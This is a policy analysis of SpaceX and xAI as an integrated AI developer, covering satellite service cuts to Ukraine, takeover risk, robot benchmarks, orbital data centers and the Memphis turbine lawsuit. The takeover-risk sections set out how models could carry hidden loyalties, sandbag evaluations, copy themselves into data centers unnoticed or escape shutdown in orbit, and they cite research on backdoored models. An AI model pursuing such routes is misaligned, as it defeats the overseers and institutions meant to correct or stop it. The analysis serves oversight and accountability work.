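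SpaceX told Axios that reports of new limits were "false" and that it had made no change to Ukraine's access. Zelensky said the company had blamed a technical issue and that he did not believe it. A technical cause is possible, since a faulty update can spread through a network over several days. But a random fault would be unlikely to produce the same threshold as in October. A fault that restored the old setting would be more plausible.

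The New Voice of Ukraine's *SpaceX still restricting Starshield for Ukrainian forces, undermining air defense* (2026) cites a Financial Times report in which senior officials in Kyiv suggested that the United States had limited the service to influence peace talks. The limits in October came during a dispute between Ukraine and the Trump administration over Ukrainian attacks on Russian oil refineries. This timing is weak evidence of political pressure, because Ukraine and the United States were arguing about something for most of the fall.

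Zelensky said on November 13 that the limits applied along the entire front line and in occupied territory, according to The Straits Times' *Zelenskiy says restrictions still in place on Starshield, hampering operations inside Ukraine* (2026). On November 24 he told Bloomberg that SpaceX was still limiting the terminals.

### A private veto or a government order

In an October 23 letter, a group of House members from Silicon Valley wrote that either a private contractor had made life-and-death decisions about national security or the president had restricted an ally's military communications (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The Telegraph's report suggests a mixture of the two, in which Musk had the idea and Trump agreed to it.

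For October, the evidence leans toward Musk having made the decision or at least started it. Sources for three news organizations said so, and two cabinet secretaries said such decisions were up to SpaceX. Trump's reported call also supports this, since a president who had ordered the cap could have ordered its removal without asking a favor. According to the senators' letter, American diplomats and soldiers in Kyiv reportedly had trouble reaching shelters during the disruption, and a government that planned the cap would probably have tried to exempt them.

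This evidence doesn't establish whether Trump approved the cap beforehand. Hegseth, Rubio and any anonymous officials who shared their interests had a reason to blame Musk, but Reuters' two sources blamed the White House. The Journal also reported that SpaceX representatives contacted the White House to agree on a statement that they had coordinated their actions. Any later account that both sides agree on is therefore somewhat suspect.

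The evidence for November is much thinner. It rests mainly on Ukrainian reports of the effects and SpaceX's denial that it changed anything.

If the government ordered the limits, SpaceX acted as an ordinary supplier, and voters can hold the president responsible. If Musk decided alone, he exercised a veto over part of another country's defense, and no shareholder or director could overrule him because he had voting control of SpaceX. Either way, the customer did not know whom to ask. Raufoglu reports in *Ukraine Still Awaiting US Answers On Starlink Restrictions As Lawmakers Demand Probe* that, more than a week after the October cap began, Ukraine's top diplomat in Washington said neither the Pentagon nor SpaceX had answered Kyiv's questions.

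### Records that would settle it

On November 13, Shaheen and Coons told SpaceX to preserve its records about Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine from September 1 onward, including messages on personal phones and encrypted apps. Their list of records is a good starting point for an investigation.

| Record | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| Contracts, task orders and terms of service | Whether SpaceX could limit speeds by itself, and which officials could order it to |
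| Logs of network configuration changes | When each cap began, where it applied, and whose account set it |
| Messages and call records before October 14 | Whether an official ordered or approved the cap in advance |
| SpaceX's legal analyses and decision memos | What reason the company gave at the time |
| Messages from October 14 to 24 | Whether officials were surprised, and how SpaceX and the White House agreed on what to say |

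The configuration logs would show whether anything changed in November, which would test SpaceX's denial. The logs alone could not settle the October dispute, because a SpaceX engineer probably entered the change regardless of who ordered it. An investigator would also have to find out where that engineer's instructions came from.

The government should have records of its own. Under ordinary federal contracts, only a contracting officer or someone acting for one can change what the supplier has to deliver, so a proper order to slow Starshield should exist in writing. If Trump approved the cap only in a phone call, there may be no such order, and investigators would have to rely on the memories of those involved.

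Several legislators have asked for these facts. DeLauro and McCollum (2026), the senior Democrats on the House committees that fund the Pentagon, asked Hegseth on October 19 who authorized the limits and under what authority. Nine senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate, according to Anadolu's *US senators seek Pentagon watchdog probe into reported Starshield disruptions in Ukraine* (2026).

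The inspector general declined to investigate. ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026) reports that his office first suggested that the senators ask the Pentagon's policy chief. The policy office replied that this was a contractual matter for the Air Force and Space Force, which manage the contract with SpaceX, and the inspector general accepted that answer. But the two services may have taken part in the decision, so they are not independent. The inspector general could have demanded most of the records in the table, so the gap in this case came from his own choice. His office said it might reconsider if new information emerged.

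### What limits the power

A contract can restrain a supplier if it sets a minimum level of service, requires notice of changes and names the officials who can order limits on service. Nobody has published the terms for Starshield in Ukraine. Hegseth suggested that SpaceX's terms of service let it impose limits, while Himes wrote that the use of commercial satellites "in no way" authorizes SpaceX to change the service on its own. Even a strong contract might not help Kyiv directly, because Ukraine gets Starshield through an agreement with the US government. Washington would probably have to enforce the terms, and it might not want to.

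The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept defense orders and fill them ahead of other orders. It could help if SpaceX refused to serve the American military. But priority does not guarantee a particular speed unless the contract specifies one. The criminal penalty for willfully disobeying is a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, and the fine alone is too small to deter SpaceX. The act also does not help other customers unless the president chooses to use it for them.

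Licensing is a weaker restraint. The Federal Communications Commission can take away SpaceX's right to use radio frequencies, and Ukraine's regulator can do the same within Ukraine. But using either power would stop the service, when a customer that has been cut off needs it restored. The powers are useful as threats only if SpaceX believes the regulators would carry them out.

Competition would do more to limit the power to cut off customers, but it will take years to develop. Cook reported that Ukraine currently has no real alternative to Starlink or Starshield and that Europe's own projects are slow and very expensive. The European operator Eutelsat's OneWeb network has over 600 satellites, less than a tenth as many as Starlink. Amazon's Leo network is still growing.

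Both competitors have also bought launches from SpaceX. OneWeb turned to SpaceX in 2022 after Russia refused to launch its satellites unless the British government sold its stake in the company. SpaceX's willingness to launch a competitor saved OneWeb a long delay, but OneWeb then depended on SpaceX instead of Russia.

### The Space Force's commercial reserve

The Space Force has tried to secure access to commercial satellites through a program called the Commercial Augmentation Space Reserve. Satellite companies that join agree in advance to provide extra capacity or priority access in a crisis, so the Pentagon doesn't have to negotiate during a war. The program resembles an older arrangement in which airlines promise to lend aircraft to the military in an emergency and receive government business in peacetime.

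The Space Force designed the reserve to cover several kinds of service, including communications, imagery and tracking objects in orbit. Its first pilot agreements, in 2025, were small and covered tracking. A reviewer should check whether a later agreement includes satellite internet and, if so, whether it sets a minimum speed for moving terminals. An agreement that promised only "capacity" would not have prevented the October cap, which limited speed when there was no shortage of capacity.

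The reserve also protects the Pentagon rather than its allies. In a large war, American forces might use their priority to take capacity that another army was relying on. SpaceX owns most of the world's working communications satellites, so a reserve would be small unless it depended on SpaceX, the company it was meant to insure against.

### Anthropic as a customer

Rival AI developers can also depend on SpaceX. SpaceX told investors that Anthropic is renting computing power in the Colossus data centers for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

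That gives Anthropic 90 days, much more warning than Ukraine had, but a large data center usually takes a year or more to build. Anthropic also uses computers from Amazon and Google, so it would probably survive the loss, though it might have to delay training a new model or limit customers' use of its existing ones.

When the companies announced the deal in May 2026, Musk wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to take the computing power back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. It is unclear whether the contract contains this condition. If it does, SpaceX has a say over the conduct of a competitor to Grok, and a reviewer should find out who decides what counts as harm and whether Anthropic can appeal. A supplier's power to shut off a dangerous model could be a useful safety check, but SpaceX is a poor judge of when to use it because it would gain customers if Claude became slower or scarcer.

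SpaceX may not need the condition to influence Anthropic. It can end the contract without giving a reason, so it could tell Anthropic privately that it disliked a new model or a public statement, and Anthropic would have to take that seriously. A reviewer should ask both companies for any messages that mention the contract together with Anthropic's policies or products.

The revenue SpaceX would lose considerably limits its power to cut off Anthropic, but Ukraine has no comparable leverage over the company. At the full rate, Anthropic pays $3.75 billion a quarter, about half of the $7.56 billion in revenue that SpaceX's AI segment reported for the third quarter of 2026. Without Anthropic, SpaceX would have to find another customer for a very large amount of computing power or use it for Grok, which earns less.

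### Dependence on a single supplier

The same method gives quite different results for SpaceX's main services.

| Service | Who can limit it | How fast | Contract | Can the customer tell who acted? | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink for Ukraine | SpaceX | Overnight | Commercial terms of service | Yes, once Musk said so | Probably years |
| Starshield for Ukraine | SpaceX; who may order it to is disputed | Overnight | US government contract, unpublished | No | Probably years |
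| Launches for the US government | SpaceX | Before any launch | Federal contracts | Yes | Years |
| Computing for Anthropic | SpaceX | 90 days under the contract; at once in practice | Rental agreement that either side can end | Probably | Months or longer |
| Grok for the Pentagon | SpaceX, if it runs the computers | At once, if so | Several agreements, mostly unpublished | Probably | Up to several months |

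Grok is the easiest to replace because the Pentagon already has other companies' models. But the six months allowed for phasing out Claude suggest that switching could still be slow. Estimates of replacement times should come from the people who use a service every day, because they know what would stop working without it.

A customer that buys several of these services also has to consider them together. In June 2025, during a public quarrel with Trump that began over a tax and spending bill, Musk announced that SpaceX would begin retiring its Dragon spacecraft, then took it back within hours. NASA had no other American spacecraft ready to carry regular crews to the International Space Station. A reviewer should therefore check whether each government contract forbids SpaceX from suspending one service because of a dispute about something else.

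## Assessing takeover risk

A company that cuts off a customer can extract money or concessions, but the customer's government, army and courts keep working. A takeover would go much further, because whoever seized power would no longer answer to those institutions.

In an AI-enabled coup, a few people use AI to seize control of a country. In a loss of control, AI systems take power for themselves, against their developer's wishes. There are no past cases to study, but a reviewer can list the steps each would require and check whether an integrated developer's assets make any of them easier.

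### How a few people could seize power with AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a detailed case for taking the risk of a takeover seriously in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking and planning strategy, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers.

They argue that coups are difficult today because even a dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse orders or leak them. Established democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

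Where that loyalty is weak, a plotter may need very few people. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, including one in which sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and one that ten soldiers carried out in Ghana in 1981. Both coups succeeded because the rest of the army did not intervene. A plotter with autonomous weapons might likewise need only a small part of a country's forces.

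Before a takeover attempt, AI could replace the staff who might refuse to help. Suppose a company replaces its senior engineers with AI agents that follow any legal instruction from management. If management told the agents to secretly make the next model loyal to the chief executive, that might be legal, in which case they would do it. Some human engineers would have objected or called a journalist.

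The next step is to give the models a hidden loyalty, so that they appear to serve their users but work for someone else at critical moments. If the company's AI agents build this loyalty into one generation of models, that generation can build it into the next. Eventually an army could buy weapons that such models had designed. The army's own tests might come too late to detect the loyalty, because by then the models would be trying to pass them.

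A few people may have exclusive access to the best AI. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, and executives could demand versions without safeguards. Once AI does most of the research, few employees may know what the newest model can do. A model loyal to the executives could also underperform on purpose in outside tests, which would hide its abilities from everyone else.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Hidden behavior is possible in principle. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. But a model that reacts to a date is far simpler than one that helps someone plot a takeover for years without being detected.

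Audits can also detect hidden objectives. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic gave four teams a model with a hidden objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, and the team that could only query the model did not. An outside auditor who could only query Grok would have the same limited access as the team that failed.

AI companies hold back some models today, which gives them a degree of exclusive access. But several companies have models of similar ability, so a plotter at one of them would face opponents with comparable AI. Also, no army has replaced its soldiers with robots.

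Forethought describes four ways for a plotter to gain military force:

- military AI systems that obey one person by design;
- military AI systems with hidden loyalties;
- hacking into military AI systems;
- building a private force quickly and in secret.

All but the last require the military to have already deployed autonomous systems. Secretly building a private force seems to best suit a company that owns factories and rockets, but the authors doubt that a chief executive would attempt it directly, calling this "riskier and less plausible". They think an executive would more likely build ordinary industrial power first, with factories and general-purpose robots, and convert it to military use only when the government tried to break up the company. An inspector would therefore learn more from what a factory could produce if someone changed its instructions than from its official purpose.

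### How AI systems could seize power themselves

Developers train models instead of writing out the models' goals, so a model can learn to pursue something its developer did not intend. To gain lasting power, it would need to reach systems it was not supposed to control, and then either avoid detection or keep running after people tried to shut it down.

In 2026, AI agents broke into outside organizations' systems without their developer intending it. These incidents show that agents can gain unauthorized access, which is one of the steps in a takeover. Keeping control after people notice is much harder, and there is no public evidence that any agent has done it.

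A coup could also turn into a loss of control. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about the Forethought report, argues that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to supervise it. If the AI had goals of its own, the plotters would already have removed the people best placed to stop it. Forethought also says that after such a coup succeeded, the AI systems might take power from the plotters. A reviewer therefore does not need to decide whether the owner or the AI system is the greater threat before asking who can stop the system.

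### What each asset would add

The table compares what an integrated developer's main assets would contribute to a takeover. Most entries are speculative because they depend on connections that may not exist.

| Asset | In a coup | In a loss of control | What it would not provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets | Leverage over a government with no other way to reach orbit | Little | Soldiers, or a force that could act in secret |
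| Communications satellites | Private links for the plotters; the power to slow or cut other people's | Links to machines beyond the reach of other networks | Control of fiber-optic cables or the military's own networks |
| Robots | In future, guards and workers who never refuse | In future, a way to repair its own computers | Much help today |
| Data centers | Computing power without an outside supplier | Room to run more copies, with no cloud company to notice | Independence from chip makers and fuel suppliers |
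| Military contracts | Influence over what officers read; force, if the model controls weapons | A possible way into military networks | Legal authority to give orders |

Communications may matter more than their place in the table suggests. Coups often succeed because they look unstoppable, which discourages resistance. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers use the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it to tell everyone that the coup already has the army's support.

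SpaceX owns satellites, a social network and one of the AI models on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal. A plotter with full control of the company could affect what people read and whether they could contact each other. But officers on GenAI.mil can also use Google's and OpenAI's models, and the armed forces have other ways to communicate, so the plotter's false claims of support would be easier to expose than in a country where everyone relied on one supplier.

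Rockets resemble missiles but are less useful for a coup, because a launch takes a pad, fuel and a large crew, and everyone nearby can see it. Withholding launches would also be a slow way to gain leverage, because satellites already in orbit would keep working.

Data centers matter most for the risk of losing control of a model. A model that copied itself to rented computers would have to pay for them, and the cloud company might notice. If it ran extra copies in its developer's own data center, only the developer's staff would be likely to notice them.

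### How well AI controls robots

Robots could eventually replace the last people whose cooperation a takeover would need, such as guards and the technicians who swap out failed chips. Several results from November 2026 help show how close AI is to doing this work.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten household and light industrial tasks, a model had five practice runs and could keep its notes and code. It then made ten scored attempts, each in a new scene.

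OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43. Astra made no mistakes at playing a toy piano, using an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Loading a dishwasher was much harder, and the models got only five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts between them. No attempt ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

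Success rates on physical robots are also rising quickly. The robotics company XDOF tested GPT-6.2 Astra on 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, trying each task 30 times. The model succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report. GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no AI had previously managed in that test.

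Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several benchmarks into an index of relative robot capabilities, which rose more than ninefold in three months after rising 2.4-fold in the previous year. General language models now rank first and second, ahead of systems built for robots. But robots are still slow, and most tasks on physical robots remain unsolved. Three months is also a short period from which to project a trend.

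Google DeepMind tested a robotics model in working car factories. The model, introduced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026), turns images and instructions into movements. At Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot used it, with a second model tracking the overall job, to pick metal brackets from bins and sort them into containers in the order the production line needed. According to the Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026), the robot succeeded 96% of the time, but the company did not disclose the number of attempts or how long the task took.

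A 96% success rate is useful when a person can fix the mistakes, but without that help, the chance of failing a task grows with each step. If a robot had a 96% chance of completing each step and could not recover from a failure, it would complete ten steps in a row 66% of the time and 50 steps only 13% of the time.

None of these tests covered hostile use. Nobody tried to hide from the robots, fight them or cut their power, and the robots did not have to guard a building or maintain a data center for months without human help. A model that can sort brackets might be useless at those jobs. The tests could also understate the danger of AI, because a drone that can't do household tasks such as loading a dishwasher can still kill someone.

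DeepMind also released a test of whether people can trick a robot's AI into doing something dangerous with harmful requests disguised as normal ones. 凤凰网科技 reported that DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of the hundreds of requests, compared with 82% for an earlier robotics model. This is good evidence that Argon is better protected against outsiders, but Argon was not the model in the car factories. We can learn little from the test about the risk of a coup from inside the company, because an owner could retrain the model to stop refusing.

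Remote access to robots may also matter more than owning them. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, predicts that AI agents may soon be able to use any robot connected to the internet, though it notes that slow thinking and network delays still make such control unreliable. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks by supervising an already trained controller. A reviewer should therefore ask who supplies each robot's controller, who can update it, and whether a person on site can override it without the network.

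### Data centers in orbit

SpaceX plans to put AI processors on satellites, and it is unclear whether anyone on the ground could stop them. JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) argues that orbital AI systems "cannot be easily shut down, sanctioned, or inspected". If that is right, someone plotting a takeover or an AI system that had escaped control could use them to avoid being stopped.

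Very little computing happens in orbit so far. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, reports that the startup Starcloud trained a language model there in late 2025, and that Axiom Space launched its first orbital data center nodes in January 2026. Companies have an ordinary business reason to put data centers in orbit. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) explains that solar panels in the right orbits receive stronger and more constant sunlight than panels on Earth.

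Jones Walker, a law firm, asks how anyone could verify compliance at a data center they cannot physically reach. This concern is mostly justified. Inspectors could examine the hardware before launch and ask for cryptographic fingerprints of the software afterwards. But they could not visit to check that the fingerprints came from the right machine, so they would depend much more on the operator's honesty than they would at a site in Memphis.

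How hard it is to shut down an AI system running in orbit depends on who is trying. The satellites' operator can do it easily, since satellites take commands from the ground. They also need regular steering and eventual replacement, and Starlink satellites last only about five years. The system's developer could therefore still shut it down unless the system had also taken over the command system.

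Without the operator's help, a government would have more trouble shutting down a data center in orbit. On Earth, police can enter a data center and a utility can cut its power, but a satellite's solar panels would keep working. Shooting satellites down would create dangerous debris, and SpaceX's plans allow for up to a million satellites. Closing one country's ground stations might not cut the satellites off, because Starlink satellites can pass data to each other by laser and send it down somewhere else.

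Governments can usually get a company's satellites shut down without physically reaching them. They can fine the company, freeze its money, or order its staff to send the shutdown command. These measures would work against SpaceX because its staff and most of its assets are on the ground, but they would fail if the staff had lost control of the satellites to an AI system or if the government did not want to act.

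The law still applies in orbit. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, countries are responsible for what their companies do in space and must supervise them, and the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it. According to CircleID, a website on internet policy, countries that host launches or ground stations can also have legal authority.

The law can still be hard to apply. The Lowy Institute's *The cloud is moving into orbit and geopolitics will follow* describes a computing job that could involve one country's satellite, another's processors, and ground stations and customers elsewhere. Within the United States, several agencies share responsibility, and Brookings' *Orbital data centers feasibility gap is a governance risk* argues that this slows policymaking.

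The US government would have most of the authority over SpaceX's orbital data centers. A European regulator that could enter a data center in Ireland would have no comparable right to enter one in orbit. These data centers would therefore be a bigger problem for other countries, and for anyone worried about what SpaceX and the US government might do together, than for US officials trying to control the company.

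### Counting the parties that could refuse

A simple model helps show how ownership could affect the chance of a takeover. Suppose a scheme needs the cooperation of several parties, such as a model developer, a data center company, a satellite operator, a weapons maker and a government office. Each blocks the scheme with probability one half, and they decide independently. The chance that the scheme passes is:

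- with five parties: (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%
- with two parties: (1/2)² = 1/4, or 25%

If each party has a one-in-two chance of blocking a scheme, going from five parties to two makes the scheme eight times as likely to pass, raising its chance from about 3% to 25%. The one-in-two chance is only an illustration. If each party blocked just one scheme in ten, the chance of passing would be 59% with five parties and 81% with two. A single inspector who blocked 97% of bad schemes would be as effective as five parties who each blocked half, so better inspection can also make up for having fewer parties.

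It is less realistic to assume that the parties decide independently. People who work for the same company hear the same explanations and may fear the same boss. To allow for this, suppose that with probability *c* all the parties follow one shared judgment, which blocks the scheme half the time. Otherwise they decide independently, as before. With *n* parties, the chance that the scheme passes is:

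*c*/2 + (1 − *c*) × (1/2)ⁿ

In this model, *c* is also the correlation between any two parties' decisions.

| Correlation (*c*) | Scheme passes five parties | Scheme passes two parties |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 12.5% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 26.6% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

Even a modest correlation of 0.2 makes the scheme four times as likely to get past five parties. At 0.5, five parties give slightly less protection than two independent ones.

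Common ownership probably does more to increase the correlation between employees' decisions to obey or refuse an order than to reduce the number of employees who could refuse. After SpaceX bought xAI, its satellite engineers and Grok engineers were still different people, and any of them could refuse an order. But one owner can now dismiss them all and give them all the same misleading account of what an order is for. If AI agents replaced them, the correlation could come close to 1, because copies of one model with the same instructions tend to make the same choice. Outside reviewers would have the same problem if they all used one company's model to check for suspicious activity.

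The model also applies only if the plotter needs every party. If any one of three suppliers is enough, and each independently refuses half the time, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5%. In that case, adding suppliers makes the scheme easier. The Pentagon's quick replacement of Anthropic shows how little one company's refusal can achieve when others are willing to sell. Competition protects customers from a supplier that cuts them off, but it also makes refusing for good reasons less effective.

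To use the model, a reviewer should pick a specific harmful order, such as shutting off an army's communications, and list only the people or organizations the plotter needs to carry it out. The reviewer can then ask whether each would know what the order was for, and who could punish them for refusing. The answers are more useful than the model's final percentage, since nobody knows the true probabilities.

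### Workers, suppliers and governments

The most practical objection to the coup argument is that infrastructure takes many people to run. SpaceX relies on thousands of employees and on outside suppliers of processors, fuel and spare parts. If its chief executive tried to use the infrastructure against the government, employees could walk out within hours and suppliers could stop deliveries.

This objection is strong today, and the robot results suggest that physical work will still need people for some time after AI has taken over much of the office work. But the objection assumes that workers would use their power against their boss, and OpenAI's staff used theirs in 2023 to help bring Sam Altman back. A reviewer should therefore find out which critical actions still need a person, and whether that person has ever refused an order and kept their job.

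Governments can also seize infrastructure. The US government has police, courts and an army. SpaceX has none of these, and it could not move a data center in Memphis out of the government's reach. Forethought replies that antitrust cases and new laws can take years, and that a chief executive could hide economic power in subsidiaries or allies' companies. This reply applies to a company that gradually becomes too powerful to control, but not to an open attack, because a government would respond to armed drones without waiting for an antitrust ruling.

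However, seizing the assets might not be enough to use them, because the government would need SpaceX's engineers to keep the satellites and rockets working. Its threat to take over the company is most believable while enough of those engineers would be willing to work for the government.

Both objections are much weaker if the government sides with the company. A president already commands the armed forces and can give many orders that officials would normally obey. Forethought lists heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. In one of its scenarios, a head of state uses AI to watch the population, bring selective lawsuits against opponents and justify emergency powers, until the legislature can no longer resist.

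An integrated developer could supply much of what such a leader would need, including AI models, surveillance satellites and communications. Nobody would have to build a secret army or wait for better robots. In terms of the model, the regulator, the Pentagon's contracting office and the company would no longer make independent decisions, though each would keep the formal right to refuse.

There is no public evidence that SpaceX and the Trump administration have planned a joint abuse of power at home. Musk and Trump quarreled openly in 2025, which suggests that their interests can diverge. But outsiders could not establish whether the company or the White House had ordered the Starshield limits in Ukraine, and such an abuse could be just as hard to trace.

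An alliance between a company and a government requires the fewest technical advances of the dangers considered here, so it deserves at least as much attention as a company that defies the government. Federal agencies that answer to the president are poor protection against such an alliance, however good their engineers are. Courts, Congress, state governments and foreign regulators have fewer technical experts, but a president cannot dismiss them.

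## Finding who is accountable for harm

A court can act only if someone is able to bring a case. To find who is accountable for a harm, a reviewer can ask who could discover it, who could sue, who could punish the company, and where each of those efforts would stop. A dispute over the power supply for SpaceX's data centers near Memphis has already gone through most of these stages.

### The gas turbines in Southaven

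In July 2025 MZX Tech, a subsidiary of xAI, bought land in Southaven, Mississippi, to generate power for the Colossus II data center about a mile away. Four days after xAI described its plans, the state's environmental regulator replied in a two-paragraph letter that the gas turbines needed no air permit. The regulator called them "mobile" because they sat on trailers, and "temporary" because each would stay for less than 12 months.

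The civil rights organization NAACP sued xAI and MZX in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act. Its *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) estimates how much nitrogen oxide, a main cause of smog, the turbines could emit.

| Turbines | Permit | Potential nitrogen oxides, tons per year |
|---|---|---|
| 27, in December 2025 | None | 1,733 |
| 33, in April 2026 | None | 2,508 |
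| A different set, approved in March 2026 | Yes | Almost 425 |

The state approved 41 turbines in that last set, according to SELC's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, a timeline by lawyers for the NAACP. The approved plant would therefore have more turbines than the one in April but emit about a sixth of the pollution. The next-largest industrial source in the Memphis area emitted 743 tons. In October, Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) reported that the unpermitted plant could emit more than 5,000 tons. All these figures come from xAI's opponents or from modeling, and they describe the turbines' potential emissions, not measured ones.

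This harm was fairly easy to discover. The NAACP counted turbines in aerial photographs and found the state's letter and the companies' own reports in public records. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities* reports that journalists used a thermal camera on a drone to film the turbines running nearly two weeks after the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ruled that such turbines need permits. Aerial photographs can't show changes to an AI model, so a data center's neighbors can learn more about its generators than about what it computes.

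The Clean Air Act also makes it unusually easy to sue by letting private groups enforce it through citizen suits. The NAACP has to show that the turbines broke the rules and that its members face some harm from them, but not that the turbines made a particular person ill. But the penalties go to the US Treasury rather than to the neighbors.

### The Justice Department's request to dismiss

On June 15 the Justice Department asked the court to let it join the case as a plaintiff and then end it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) argued as follows:

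1. The Clean Air Act lets the government join any citizen suit.
2. A plaintiff can normally drop a case before the defendant answers it.
3. The Constitution gives the executive branch the power to enforce federal law, so a private group cannot seek penalties over the government's objection.

The motion quoted a sworn statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief. He said Grok's continued operation "is a matter of paramount national security". Grok, he said, was one of only three AI models suitable for critical work on secret and top-secret networks. He said limits on its energy or computing power, such as those the NAACP wanted, would "severely" affect many military tools. He also credited Grok with a role in strikes on 2,000 targets in Iran.

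The quoted passages are a better argument for Grok than for the turbines. They do not show that the military's copies of Grok run on power from Southaven, and SpaceX was already renting some of its Colossus capacity to Anthropic. If power ran short, SpaceX might have been able to serve the Pentagon before Anthropic, its competitor. The NAACP also wanted the turbines off only until xAI had permits for them. Still, a sudden loss of power could delay the training of future versions of Grok.

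The government argued that courts cannot review its reasons for declining to enforce a law, and it did not ask the judge to weigh any of this. If that argument had won, the statement would have helped to justify ending the case without anyone cross-examining Stanley. A lawyer for the NAACP told reporters that the request was not about national security but a "desperate attempt to protect wealthy tech companies", according to ABC News' *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center*.

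The United States had never before joined a citizen suit against a private company to demand that the suit be dismissed, according to Harvard EELP's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*. The Clean Air Act lets the government block such a suit by prosecuting the violation itself, but the government was not doing so. Beveridge & Diamond's *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits* compares the dismissal power the government claimed with its power under the False Claims Act, an anti-fraud law that expressly lets the Justice Department dismiss some private suits brought over fraud against the government. The comparison partly weakens the government's argument, because Congress evidently knew how to write such a power and left it out of the Clean Air Act.

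In July the head of the EPA, Lee Zeldin, joined the request to stop the suit over turbines without permits, although the EPA had ruled that such turbines need them. Kanu and Wittenberg (2026), in *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI*, reported that his joining corrected an apparent mistake in the original filing.

### The rulings of October 2026

On October 19, Judge Debra Brown allowed the government to join the NAACP's pollution suit against xAI but not to end it. The government had already appealed in September, treating her delay as a refusal. She called that appeal premature, and the appeals court declined to pause the case, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) quotes the brief in which xAI supported a pause, telling the appeals court that the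 military relies on Grok for targeting. The Justice Department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the suit, according to Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026).

In her latest ruling, on October 30, Brown rejected xAI's own attempt to have the case thrown out. She held that the plant is not a "mobile source" and that citizen suits are constitutional. She accepted that the state had told xAI it needed no permit, but said the state's view did not bind the court (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She also confirmed that the NAACP has the right to sue (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX's Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*). She has not yet decided whether xAI must pay or stop.

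The site's military role has not defeated the lawsuit, but it has brought xAI a powerful ally and prolonged the dispute. The state and federal agencies that would normally enforce the permit rules are both on the company's side, so a private group is the only active enforcer.

| Route | Who can use it | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| State enforcement | Mississippi's regulator | It decided that the turbines needed no permit |
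| Federal enforcement | The EPA and the Justice Department | Both want the suit dismissed |
| Citizen suit | Groups with members nearby | Open, though a higher court could still close it |
| Claims for illness | Neighbors | They must prove that these turbines caused it |
| Claims for noise | Neighbors | They must choose the right company to sue |

A parent company is not automatically liable for what its subsidiary does, even when one person controls both. Residents who sued three Musk companies over generator noise told the court they would accept SpaceX leaving the case, according to Law360's *Residents Ask To Drop SpaceX From Data Center Noise Suit*.

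If the NAACP wins, the court could impose up to $124,426 a day for each violation:

- One violation lasting a year: 365 × $124,426 = $45.4 million
- SpaceX's capital spending on AI in the third quarter of 2026: $16.4 billion ÷ 92 days = $178 million a day

The maximum penalty for a year-long violation equals about six hours of SpaceX's AI spending. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would be $1.2 billion, or about a week of that spending. An order to switch off the turbines would hurt SpaceX much more than the fine.

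### When a military AI system injures someone

A power plant is a simple case because its harm is visible and a law lets outsiders sue. But if a military version of Grok gave soldiers the wrong location for a target and a missile killed civilians or other soldiers, the victims' families would face several legal barriers.

The families would have trouble suing the government. Under a 1950 Supreme Court decision, *Feres v. United States*, soldiers cannot sue it for injuries that arise from their service. The law that allows most injury claims against the government also excludes claims over wartime combat and harm in foreign countries. The families would probably turn to the supplier, which could raise the government contractor defense.

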